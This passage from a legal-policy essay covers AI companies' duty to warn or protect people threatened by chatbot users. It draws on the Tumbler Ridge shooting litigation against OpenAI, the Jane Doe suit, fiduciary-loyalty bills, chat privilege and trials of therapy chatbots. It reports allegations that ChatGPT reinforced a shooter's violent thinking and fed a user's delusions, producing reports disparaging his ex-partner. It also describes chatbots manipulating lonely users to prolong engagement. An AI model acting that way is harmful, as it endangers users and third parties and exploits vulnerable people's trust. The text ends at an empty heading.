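In April 2026, Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, made the fullest case for extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies. Lior argues that a company that has special knowledge of a serious danger is in a similar position to a therapist, and that disclosure is in one respect easier for the company to justify, because therapists owe patients strict confidentiality while the privacy rules for AI companies are much weaker. Lior's approach would also let courts apply ordinary negligence law to what employees knew and did, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

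Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes a narrow duty, triggered by a conversation that software has flagged and humans have reviewed. Courts could begin with the most serious and credible threats. Lior recognizes that a broader duty could produce many false alarms and encourage companies to watch their users more closely, or to stop looking so that they know less, though Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance.

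The case of Jonathan Gavalas, the Florida man whose father has sued Google over his son's suicide, shows how hard the narrow trigger would be to maintain. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior suggests that this could support a duty to protect him, for example by limiting his access or alerting the authorities. But automatic flags do not show that anyone reviewed the conversations. Gavalas was also the person in danger, and the court in *Bellah* refused to apply *Tarasoff* to suicide. Lior may be right that Google should have acted, but the narrow rule would not clearly have required it.

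The argument from weak privacy rules also has a problem. Legislatures did not intend the weak protection of chatbot conversations to encourage reporting, and many critics consider it a mistake. If a state gave users more confidentiality, Lior's justification would weaken. A better argument is that even therapists, who owe strong confidentiality, must break it in response to a serious threat, so a company that owes less can hardly claim a greater right to stay silent.

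The strongest practical objection to this duty is scale. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question, while a reviewer at an AI company has a transcript and must decide about a stranger, possibly in another country. The reviewer may also see more threats in a week than a therapist hears in a career, and a company afraid of lawsuits could report all of them. A duty limited to reasonable care would in principle protect a reviewer who honestly judged a threat too weak to report, but a jury would evaluate that judgment only after someone had died.

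### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had detected the account in June 2025, and people then reviewed it to decide whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. After the attack, when her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account and gave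 it to the police.

Victims and their families instead allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's government alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other senior executives rejected the safety team's advice (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). 정 (2026), a South Korean lawyer, reports in the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that OpenAI denies the involvement of particular executives. 정 also notes that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, or that a report would have prevented the attack.

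| | OpenAI's position | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Review in June 2025 | Admits that staff reviewed the flagged account and banned it without telling the police | Two reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities |
| Reason for not reporting | The conversations did not meet its threshold; denies that particular executives took part | Altman and other executives overruled the safety team |
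| Second account | Admits that she opened one and that OpenAI found it only after the attack | She used it to keep planning violence and for a kind of therapy |
| ChatGPT's replies | Argues that the First Amendment protects them | The model accepted and reinforced her violent thinking |
| Effect of a report | Says it would refer the same account to the police today | A report in 2025 would have prevented the attack |

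In April 2026 Altman wrote to the town that he was deeply sorry the company had not alerted the police. The apology is some evidence of regret, but it does not establish that OpenAI had a legal duty. The company's threshold does not settle the matter in its favor either, because OpenAI wrote it and a court would have to decide whether reasonable care required a lower one.

Causation could be as difficult to prove as duty. If OpenAI had called the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in June 2025, officers would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds for an arrest. The campus police in *Tarasoff* detained a man who had made a specific threat, then released him. The plaintiffs need evidence of what the RCMP would have done, such as removing weapons or arranging treatment.

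### The suits over Tumbler Ridge

Victims and relatives filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April. After mediation failed, teachers, students and a principal also sued on September 2, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the 30 new suits because it had left the mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

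British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, accusing OpenAI of negligence and unsafe design. The province wants compensation for past and future costs, including emergency response and help for the community. It also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to threats of violence. Such an order would affect far more people than damages would, since it could change how OpenAI treats every ChatGPT user who writes about violence.

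OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves British Columbia's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death law could leave some families with little more than funeral costs.

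A move to Canada could also change the legal duty, because *Tarasoff* does not bind Canadian courts. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a psychiatrist may reveal even privileged information to prevent a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group, but it did not rule that the psychiatrist has a duty to do so.

Some plaintiffs have sued in British Columbia anyway. In the claim described in Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly let ChatGPT give the shooter "pseudo-psychological treatment" and therefore had a duty to report her. They are trying to establish that de facto counseling creates a special relationship.

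Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, made a similar argument in California in October, citing *Tarasoff* and saying that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. On November 18, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 federal suits. It replied to Stacey that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, McIntyre reports.

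That reply is correct about the statute but does not fully answer Stacey. California's statute limits the liability of psychotherapists, so a company outside the profession cannot claim its protection either. He can still ask the court to recognize a new relationship under the common law, as it did for universities. *Thompson* is a greater obstacle for him, unless the chats identify a person or a school. *Volk* would help him more, but it is Washington law and concerns mental health professionals.

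OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. This defense applies much better to the design claim, that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's thinking, than to the claim that OpenAI failed to report her. The reporting claim concerns what OpenAI did after reading her words, so a court could decide it without judging anything ChatGPT wrote. A judge could dismiss the design claim on constitutional grounds and still have to decide whether OpenAI should have called the police.

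### How OpenAI changed its rules for calling the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that if a user seemed to be planning to harm others, a small trained team would review the conversation, and the company might contact the police if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

After the attack, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and told it to change its practices. O'Leary replied on February 26 that the company had already loosened its criteria for referrals with help from experts in mental health, behavior and policing. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence before OpenAI would consider a referral. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks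 on the thresholds its software uses.

The old criteria would have missed people who plan violence but don't describe the whole plan to a chatbot. The new ones leave more to judgment, so OpenAI will probably report more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has not entirely dropped the requirement of a credible and imminent risk, and the letter does not explain how reviewers should measure one.

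O'Leary dated the change in criteria to "several months" before the letter. The timing could matter in court because federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using safety measures adopted after an injury as proof of carelessness, but do not protect measures adopted earlier. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 10, the plaintiffs could ask why it did not look again at accounts it had already banned. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister later asked for a similar review, in which the company would reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the RCMP.

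Other companies mostly reserve the right to act. Under their privacy policies, Anthropic and Google may disclose information to protect people's safety, so an employee can call the police, but the companies don't promise anyone like Daniel that this will happen.

### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. The man accused of the shooting allegedly had long conversations with ChatGPT beforehand, including about weapons. TechSpot reports that Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges ChatGPT contributed to the attack, and that the state's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone.

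If no employee had reviewed the conversations before the shooting, OpenAI's argument is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because Lior's narrow duty would not have arisen and a jury would have no safety team decision to examine. A Florida appeals court also rejected *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because it doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence. Florida's legislature has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police, but the statute does not mention software companies.

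The claim that ChatGPT's own answers helped the gunman can rest on a different duty. Under *McCain*, the Florida decision that the judge applied in *Garcia*, a company must take care not to create a foreseeable risk to others. Plaintiffs who rely on *McCain* do not need to show that OpenAI had a role like a therapist's, but they must prove that the answers made the attack more likely or more deadly.

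### The Jane Doe suit

A woman suing as Jane Doe has a case closer to Daniel's. *Complaint* (Moghaddas, 2026), filed in San Francisco on April 9, 2026, alleges that her former boyfriend came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. It alleges that ChatGPT endorsed these beliefs and, after she ended the relationship, produced dozens of clinical-looking reports portraying her as manipulative and dishonest. He allegedly sent such reports to her family, friends and clients.

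According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged his account in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it. An employee reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake, and restored it. Doe alleges that the chats named people he was stalking, including her, and that OpenAI warned none of them. She reported him to the company in November. It called her report extremely serious and troubling, but she alleges that it took no action against the account. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court later found him unfit to stand trial.

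Doe has not seen his chats, so she bases her account on what he sent her, his descriptions of the conversations, and emails on which he copied her. If the chats confirm her account, she has better evidence than the Tumbler Ridge families on two of the hardest elements. The company's own records would identify her as a target, and she had warned it of the danger herself. She also claims negligent entrustment, which usually involves lending a car to someone clearly unfit to drive. This claim lets her argue that OpenAI acted by restoring the account, rather than that it failed to rescue her.

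In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, the law professor Eugene Volokh doubts most of the plaintiff's claims because she alleges severe distress but apparently no physical injury. He also cites a long line of cases in which the First Amendment blocked negligence suits over films, songs and games that allegedly led people to violence. He suggests a defamation claim might succeed where the others fail, but she had not made one.

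The free-speech cases are less of an obstacle to the order Doe most wants, which would make OpenAI act on credible reports and warn people its records identify as targets. In those cases, no employee of the publisher had read a threat against a named person. A court might still hesitate to require such warnings, because OpenAI would have to search users' private conversations for potential victims, contact strangers, and decide how much of each conversation to reveal.

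### Whether any court or legislature has imposed the duty

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether an AI company must warn or protect someone whom a user threatens. OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits is pending before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley. Her December 3 order dealt with unsealing the shooter's chats and did not rule on the duty, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). *Garcia* found a different obligation, a duty not to create a risk to users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions, and her estate's suit could also require a California court to decide what OpenAI owes people who never used its product.

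American states do not appear to have passed laws creating such a duty either. The crisis protocols in the seven state chatbot laws do not cover threats against other people. The Logic reported that Canadian ministers threatened in February to change the rules themselves through two bills on privacy and online harms. By early December, no Canadian statute requiring AI companies to report threats appears to have followed, and a new one would not normally apply to what OpenAI did in June 2025.

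Lawmakers who want to impose a duty can copy existing laws. American federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they discover, but expressly does not require them to search for it. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is closer to the present problem. It requires a company that hosts users' information to promptly tell the authorities when it learns of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot company counts as a host. If it does, it could have to report a message like Mara's in Europe on suspicion alone, a much lower standard than the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI looked for in 2025.

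## The view that companies owe users loyalty and confidentiality

Supporters of a duty of loyalty argue that a company whose product invites people to confide in it should put those people's interests ahead of its own, as a doctor or lawyer must, and should keep what they say confidential. Without these duties, a company could tell Mara that its chatbot is software, show her a crisis line number and call the police about Daniel, and still use everything she confides to keep her paying.

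### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary is someone who must act for another person's benefit within a particular relationship, as lawyers, trustees and doctors do. The duty of loyalty forbids fiduciaries to profit at the other person's expense without that person's informed consent. They also owe care, meaning reasonable skill and attention, and confidentiality.

The law imposes these duties because clients have to trust a professional who knows more than they do. A patient usually can't tell whether an operation is necessary, so she depends on the judgment of a surgeon who would earn money from it. Mara is in a similar position. The company has a record of the fears and grievances she shared over two months, while she knows little about how it makes money from her and can't easily tell whether a reply serves her or the company.

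A duty of loyalty covers conduct that negligence law might not. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had not told his patient that he was doing potentially lucrative research on the patient's cells. California's highest court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that could affect their medical judgment. A disloyal fiduciary may have to hand over the resulting profit even if the client lost nothing. This remedy could help users whose only harm is loneliness, which negligence law rarely compensates.

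Courts sometimes find a fiduciary relationship outside the established professions, when one person knowingly accepts another's trust. They rarely find one between a business and an ordinary customer, and Mara's company would point out that it disclaimed any such role in its terms of use. Supporters have therefore mostly asked legislatures to create the duty.

### From protecting data to designing a loyal chatbot

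In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the law professor Jack Balkin applied the idea to internet companies. He used the term "information fiduciary" for someone whose relationship with another person brings special duties over that person's information. The law can stop a doctor from selling a patient's secrets without violating free speech, and Balkin thought it could restrain online companies in a similar way. *Chiles* makes it harder to use this argument to regulate what a chatbot says, but it has less bearing on what a company does with Mara's own words.

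Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) bases the duties on users' dependence and vulnerability. These would "run with the data", so a contractor that received Mara's messages would have the same duties.

Privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog extended the idea from how companies handle data to how they design products. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes barring companies from building digital tools that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The more people expose to a company, the more it would owe them, so it would owe more to Mara than to someone who asked for a recipe. In written answers to the US Senate, Hartzog (2023) applied this reasoning to language models.

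Critics called a duty of loyalty too vague to follow. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards responded by proposing specific rules for five activities, including collecting data, personalizing a service, influencing users, and deciding who else may see their information.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, gives a different reason for the duty. Companies design chatbots to seem attentive and competent, and Erickson argues that a company that makes its product behave like an adviser takes on an adviser's obligations. On this account, a company could betray Mara even if it deleted each of her messages as soon as the chatbot replied.

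Erickson asks for several features in a loyal chatbot:

- It acts in good faith for the user's best interests, which sometimes means refusing a request, and it adjusts its behavior when someone shows signs of distress.
- It discloses conflicts of interest, for example at the top of a message. A chatbot advising on small-business loans would have to reveal that payday lenders fund the platform. If a conflict is serious enough, it declines to answer.
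- It asks about privacy preferences at the start of a conversation and explains what the user gives up by choosing more or less personalization. The company encrypts the data, deletes it on request and generally shares it only with explicit permission.
- It admits uncertainty and gently challenges the user's impulses.
- It takes account of cultural differences in what people consider good for them.

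The company may still want people to use the product often, but it must put their interests first when the two conflict.

Disclosure is the weakest of these requirements for a de facto counselor. The company's main conflict of interest is that it earns more if Mara keeps coming back, and that conflict applies to every reply it sends her. She would soon ignore a notice about it, and the notice would not make the replies any better.

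### What loyalty would forbid

A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from having its chatbot prolong conversations for revenue. If a user said good night at two in the morning, the chatbot could not plead loneliness or raise a new worry to keep her typing. A company that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind each extra reply, but an attached user is less likely to cancel, and a company that sells advertising can earn money directly from a longer conversation. A long conversation would not by itself breach the duty, since someone may need one on a bad night. The best evidence of a breach would be the company's own experiments, for instance if it kept the version that retained more users after finding that this version left lonely people worse off.

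A duty of loyalty would bar the company from steering users toward advertisers. If a user wrote that she couldn't sleep, the chatbot could not recommend an online clinic in return for payment from the clinic. Utah already limits advertising by mental health chatbots, but a general duty of loyalty would also cover less obvious conflicts of interest, such as ranking the company's own paid service above a free support group.

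A company would clearly breach its duty of loyalty if its chatbot discouraged users from seeking human help. The chatbot could not, for example, tell Mara that a therapist would only judge her. Crisis protocols would not catch that reply. Under a duty of loyalty, the chatbot would encourage her to call her sister, even if she then canceled her subscription.

Flattery is a harder case because Mara may want it. A duty to serve her best interests requires someone to decide what those are, and the company may decide badly. Erickson would let a chatbot discuss vaping with an adult while warning of the risks, and would weigh a harm's severity, its likelihood and whether it affects other people. Lawyers reduce the same problem by letting clients set the goals. Mara never told the chatbot what she wanted from two months of conversation, so it would have to ask.

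### Serving users and shareholders at once

The best-known critics of the fiduciary model are David Pozen, a law professor, and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they argue that the model conflicts with Delaware corporate law, which governs many large American companies and makes directors answerable to shareholders. If a company makes its money from users' data and attention, loyalty to users would undermine the business its directors are supposed to run. They also fear that the model would make lawmakers complacent about the power of large platforms and delay stronger regulation. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that the model's supporters have been vague about how to reconcile duties to users with duties to shareholders.

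Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) responds to the objection that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. It argues that this conflict is easier to resolve than it looks, because directors must pursue profit within the law. A statute requiring loyalty to users would bind a company as safety laws do, and shareholders have no right to profits from breaking it. Asset managers with shareholders of their own already owe fiduciary duties to their clients.

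OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This weakens the claim that corporate law compels them to put profit first. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and it requires directors to weigh Mara's interests against profit, which is less than loyalty to her would require.

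Khan and Pozen's practical point still holds despite these replies. A company under pressure to grow will interpret "best interests" in its own favor, and regulators cannot see most of the relevant decisions. A ban on a particular practice, such as using chats to target advertisements, would be easier to enforce than a general duty.

### Bills that would impose loyalty

No American state appears to have enacted a general duty of loyalty for chatbot companies. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills updated in May 2026, lists only one bill in that category, North Carolina's SB 624. The bill was still in committee in March, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026).

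The North Carolina General Assembly's later *Senate Bill 963* (2026) closely follows Richards and Hartzog's ideas and vocabulary. It would forbid companies from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". Companies whose products offer companionship, emotional support or long humanlike conversation would also have to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and put users' wellbeing ahead of keeping them engaged. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for at least $1,000, and terms of use could not waive that right.

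The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2026. A senator also tried to add a chatbot duty of loyalty to another bill, but the amendment, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), is stamped "tabled".

SB 963's duty in emergencies covers users who intend to harm others, and would require the company to detect, report and mitigate the danger. But the company would have to do so in a way that prioritizes "the safety and well-being of users", which leaves a gap because Daniel is not a user. A duty of loyalty naturally puts users first, because a fiduciary owes its obligations to the client.

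The bill would also require messages in mental health support and several other fields to be deleted automatically after 30 days. That would protect Mara from leaks, but it would destroy half of her two-month record before her lawyer could use it to show how the chatbot had treated her.

The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), drafted by three consumer and child advocacy groups, is a more specific alternative. It would prohibit companies from selling chats or using them to target advertisements, which the groups say Meta has already begun to do. Companies could profile a user's emotions only as far as needed to fulfill the user's request. Government bodies would need a wiretap warrant to compel access to chats. The bill would also prohibit companies from claiming that chats are confidential, an implicit admission that its other protections fall short of what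 a therapist offers.

### The psychotherapist privilege

Confidentiality stops a therapist from choosing to reveal what a patient said, while privilege stops a court from forcing the therapist to reveal it. Federal courts nationwide have recognized a psychotherapist privilege since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen in 1991 and then had about 50 counseling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker. Allen's family sued her and asked for the social worker's notes. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over even after the judge ordered them to. The judge told jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

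The Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that a legal privilege protected the notes. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that therapy works only if patients speak freely, and that the mere possibility of disclosure could stop them. Courts would lose little evidence, because without the privilege patients would not make many of the damaging admissions. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege. The Court also refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence in each case, because patients then could not know in advance whether their words would stay confidential.

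Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that many people get more help from their mothers than from a therapist, yet no privilege protects what they tell their mothers. His comparison now applies to chatbots. If privilege depended on how much a conversation helps, many unprotected conversations would qualify for it.

### Why chats with AI have no such privilege

Courts have not extended the privilege to chatbots. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, explains that recognized privileges require a trusting human relationship, a recipient with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a protected purpose such as treatment, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. Mara's chats arguably have a therapeutic purpose on some nights, but she also uses the chatbot for other things, so a court would have to separate the therapeutic messages from the rest. The company promises privacy only in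 its terms of service, which it can change.

Stevens's argument about lost evidence is also weaker here, because millions of people already confide in chatbots without a privilege. But some of them may wrongly believe they have one and might say less if they knew the truth.

According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*, a court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. Most of the conversations belonged to users with no connection to the case. Courts have protected some chats that people without lawyers used to prepare their own lawsuits, but the rules they applied cover legal work and would not help Mara.

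OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that conversations with AI need the same level of protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. But in a privacy suit in August 2026, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms that allow the company to disclose users' prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). In another case, users allege that outside contractors review millions of private chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Keeping conversations from courts is hard to justify if the company can share them with its business partners.

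### Proposals to protect the conversations

Arizona came closest to creating a privilege. Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2410* (2026), which had one operative sentence, would have made a conversation with AI privileged whenever the same conversation with a human professional would have been. The sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, wanted to leave the details to the courts because he thought AI changes too fast for the legislature to keep up (News From The States). The House passed the bill 53 to 4 (Arizona Senate (2026)), but a Senate committee held it in March and it died in June (BillTrack50 (2026)).

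The bill would probably have covered much of what Mara wrote about her depression. But it did not require the company to keep her messages confidential, so the company could have mined them for advertising even if they were privileged in court.

Robbins would do nearly the reverse. He wants legislatures to limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and how they use them, and to allow emergency disclosure under a judge's supervision, but he would still let courts order companies to produce the chats. He worries that a privilege would mainly shield companies from scrutiny. That worry is less serious when the user sues, because a privilege normally belongs to the client, who can waive it, but much more serious when someone like Daniel sues and needs Mara's conversations to prove what the company knew.

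### The order to unseal the Tumbler Ridge chats

A court order in the Tumbler Ridge suits shows how little protection these conversations have now. On December 3, 2026, Judge Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep sealed. CP24 reports that she set the release for December 8. She excluded conversations about making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about filing those under seal.

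American courts presume that the public may see court records, so OpenAI had to give specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. Corley found that it had not, and she called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. OpenAI also cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for sealing and the province opposed it. Corley also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases.

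OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that generally bars email providers and similar services from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Another company might make a better argument, but the ruling will encourage litigants to treat chats as ordinary business records.

If the act did apply, it would also affect the duty to protect. It lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but has no matching exception for telling the person in danger. A company could report Mara to the police but might not be able to warn Daniel, unless her acceptance of its terms counted as consent.

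A privilege like the one for therapy would have changed the Tumbler Ridge litigation far more than a sealing order would. The victims' families might never have obtained the conversations, although they could still have asked for OpenAI's internal discussions about the account. Secrecy is also at issue in Canada, where OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

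### How therapists keep secrets and still report threats

Under strict confidentiality, the company could not disclose Mara's message about Daniel, but a duty to protect would require it to do so. Newman (2026), in *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets*, reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooting and a weapons raid in France have drawn more attention to this conflict.

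Therapists must generally keep what patients tell them secret, with the narrow exception for danger that *Tarasoff* described. Stevens recognized a similar limit in a footnote in *Jaffee*, writing that the privilege must sometimes give way if only a therapist's disclosure can prevent serious harm. A therapist in Mara's case could tell the police about the threat without telling them about her antidepressant.

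A therapist who reports a patient's threat may still be barred from testifying about it at trial. In *United States v. Chase* (2003), a psychiatrist told the authorities that her patient had threatened to kill FBI agents. A federal appeals court held that she could disclose the threats to protect the agents, but that the psychotherapist-patient privilege should have kept her from testifying against him. California state courts are less protective and have allowed therapists to testify about the statements that led them to warn someone.

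A legislature could apply the *Chase* approach to chatbots. The company could report only the threat and what the police need to find Daniel, and prosecutors could not later use the rest of Mara's conversations to convict her. That would preserve some of the trust that confidentiality is supposed to create, but prosecutors would lose evidence in a few serious cases.

Altman's proposal has exceptions to confidentiality for threats to life and plans to harm others, much like those that apply to therapists. Therapists hear such threats in the ordinary course of their work, but a company with millions of users has to search for them, so the proposal depends on automated systems that monitor conversations for serious misuse. Everyone who confides in the chatbot would therefore give up some privacy so that the company could find the few who are dangerous.

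Some engineers would rather make the chats unreadable to the company. A model can run on the user's own device, or in a protected part of a server that hides the text from the provider. A court generally can't make a company hand over text it can't read. But the company couldn't review Mara's threat either, unless the system sent flagged messages to human reviewers. A legislature that wanted companies to protect people like Daniel would have to require that exception, and then limit what else could be disclosed under it.

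## Does confiding in a chatbot help people or harm them?

People who want to reserve therapy for licensed professionals expect AI counseling to do more harm than good, and people who worry about access to care expect the opposite. Researchers have tested parts of this question in trials that randomly assign some people to use a chatbot. In most trials, chatbots modestly reduced depression over a few weeks. The results on loneliness are worse, and few trials included people in serious danger.

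### Trials of chatbots as treatment

Researchers at Dartmouth trained a chatbot called Therabot on model dialogues between therapists and patients. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), was the first trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot over four weeks, for six hours in total on average, while the others were put on a waiting list.

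Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures overstate the chatbot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved too. Depressed users' scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 points for those who waited.

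During the trial, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correct inappropriate chatbot responses, such as medical advice, 13 times. Because the trial tested a chatbot under clinical supervision, it is good evidence for letting clinicians offer such a product but much weaker evidence for an unsupervised chatbot.

Three trials from 2026 used the same depression questionnaire. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel et al.) tested Kai, a therapy program that works through messaging apps, on university students in Israel. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak et al.) compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT, which then ran mostly on GPT-4o. *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*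 (Zhu, Gu et al.) compared Nancy, which runs on a model specialized for counseling, with ChatGPT, an educational e-book and a waiting list.

| Chatbot | Participants in the trial | Length | Extra fall in depression score, compared with waiting or no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults (the result is for those with major depression) | 4 weeks | 3.5 points |
| Kai | 995 students in mild to moderate distress | 12 weeks | 2.0 points |
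| ChatMind | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | 2.7 points |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Same trial as ChatMind | 3 weeks | 2.5 points |
| Nancy | 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms | 28 days | 3.0 points |
| ChatGPT | Same trial as Nancy | 28 days | About 0.8 points |

Kuta and colleagues estimate that the smallest change that usually matters to a patient is about 3.3 points. Only Therabot's average gain exceeds that, though some people may gain more than the average. The gains were about 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) for Therabot, 0.61 for Nancy, 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT in the ChatMind trial. Older systems produced somewhat smaller gains. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes a pooled analysis of 18 studies from 2016 to 2024, with average gains of 0.26 for depression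 and 0.19 for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports a gain of 0.40 for depression and no significant effect on anxiety.

Kai reduced anxiety more than weekly group therapy with licensed psychologists did. Among students who began with clinical anxiety, 57.9% of Kai's users fell below the clinical threshold, compared with 14.4% of those in group therapy, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. But group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so it was a weak comparison. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, adds that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai and that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. They may have felt better, or the chatbot may have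 replaced treatment they still needed. That uncertainty is a reason to require chatbots to ask users later whether they got help.

The two trials of ChatGPT had different results. In the smaller one, ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind, but the groups were small and more than a third of the participants never completed the final survey. In the larger trial, Nancy outperformed ChatGPT by 0.44 standard deviations on depression and 0.35 on anxiety. Unexpectedly, people in that trial who received the e-book finished almost 3 points higher on depression than people who received nothing. The e-book is unlikely to have caused this, so the groups may have differed in some other way.

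If Nancy's advantage is real, a ban like Illinois's has the wrong target, since its first effect was to remove a dedicated therapy app.

### What therapists think of the answers

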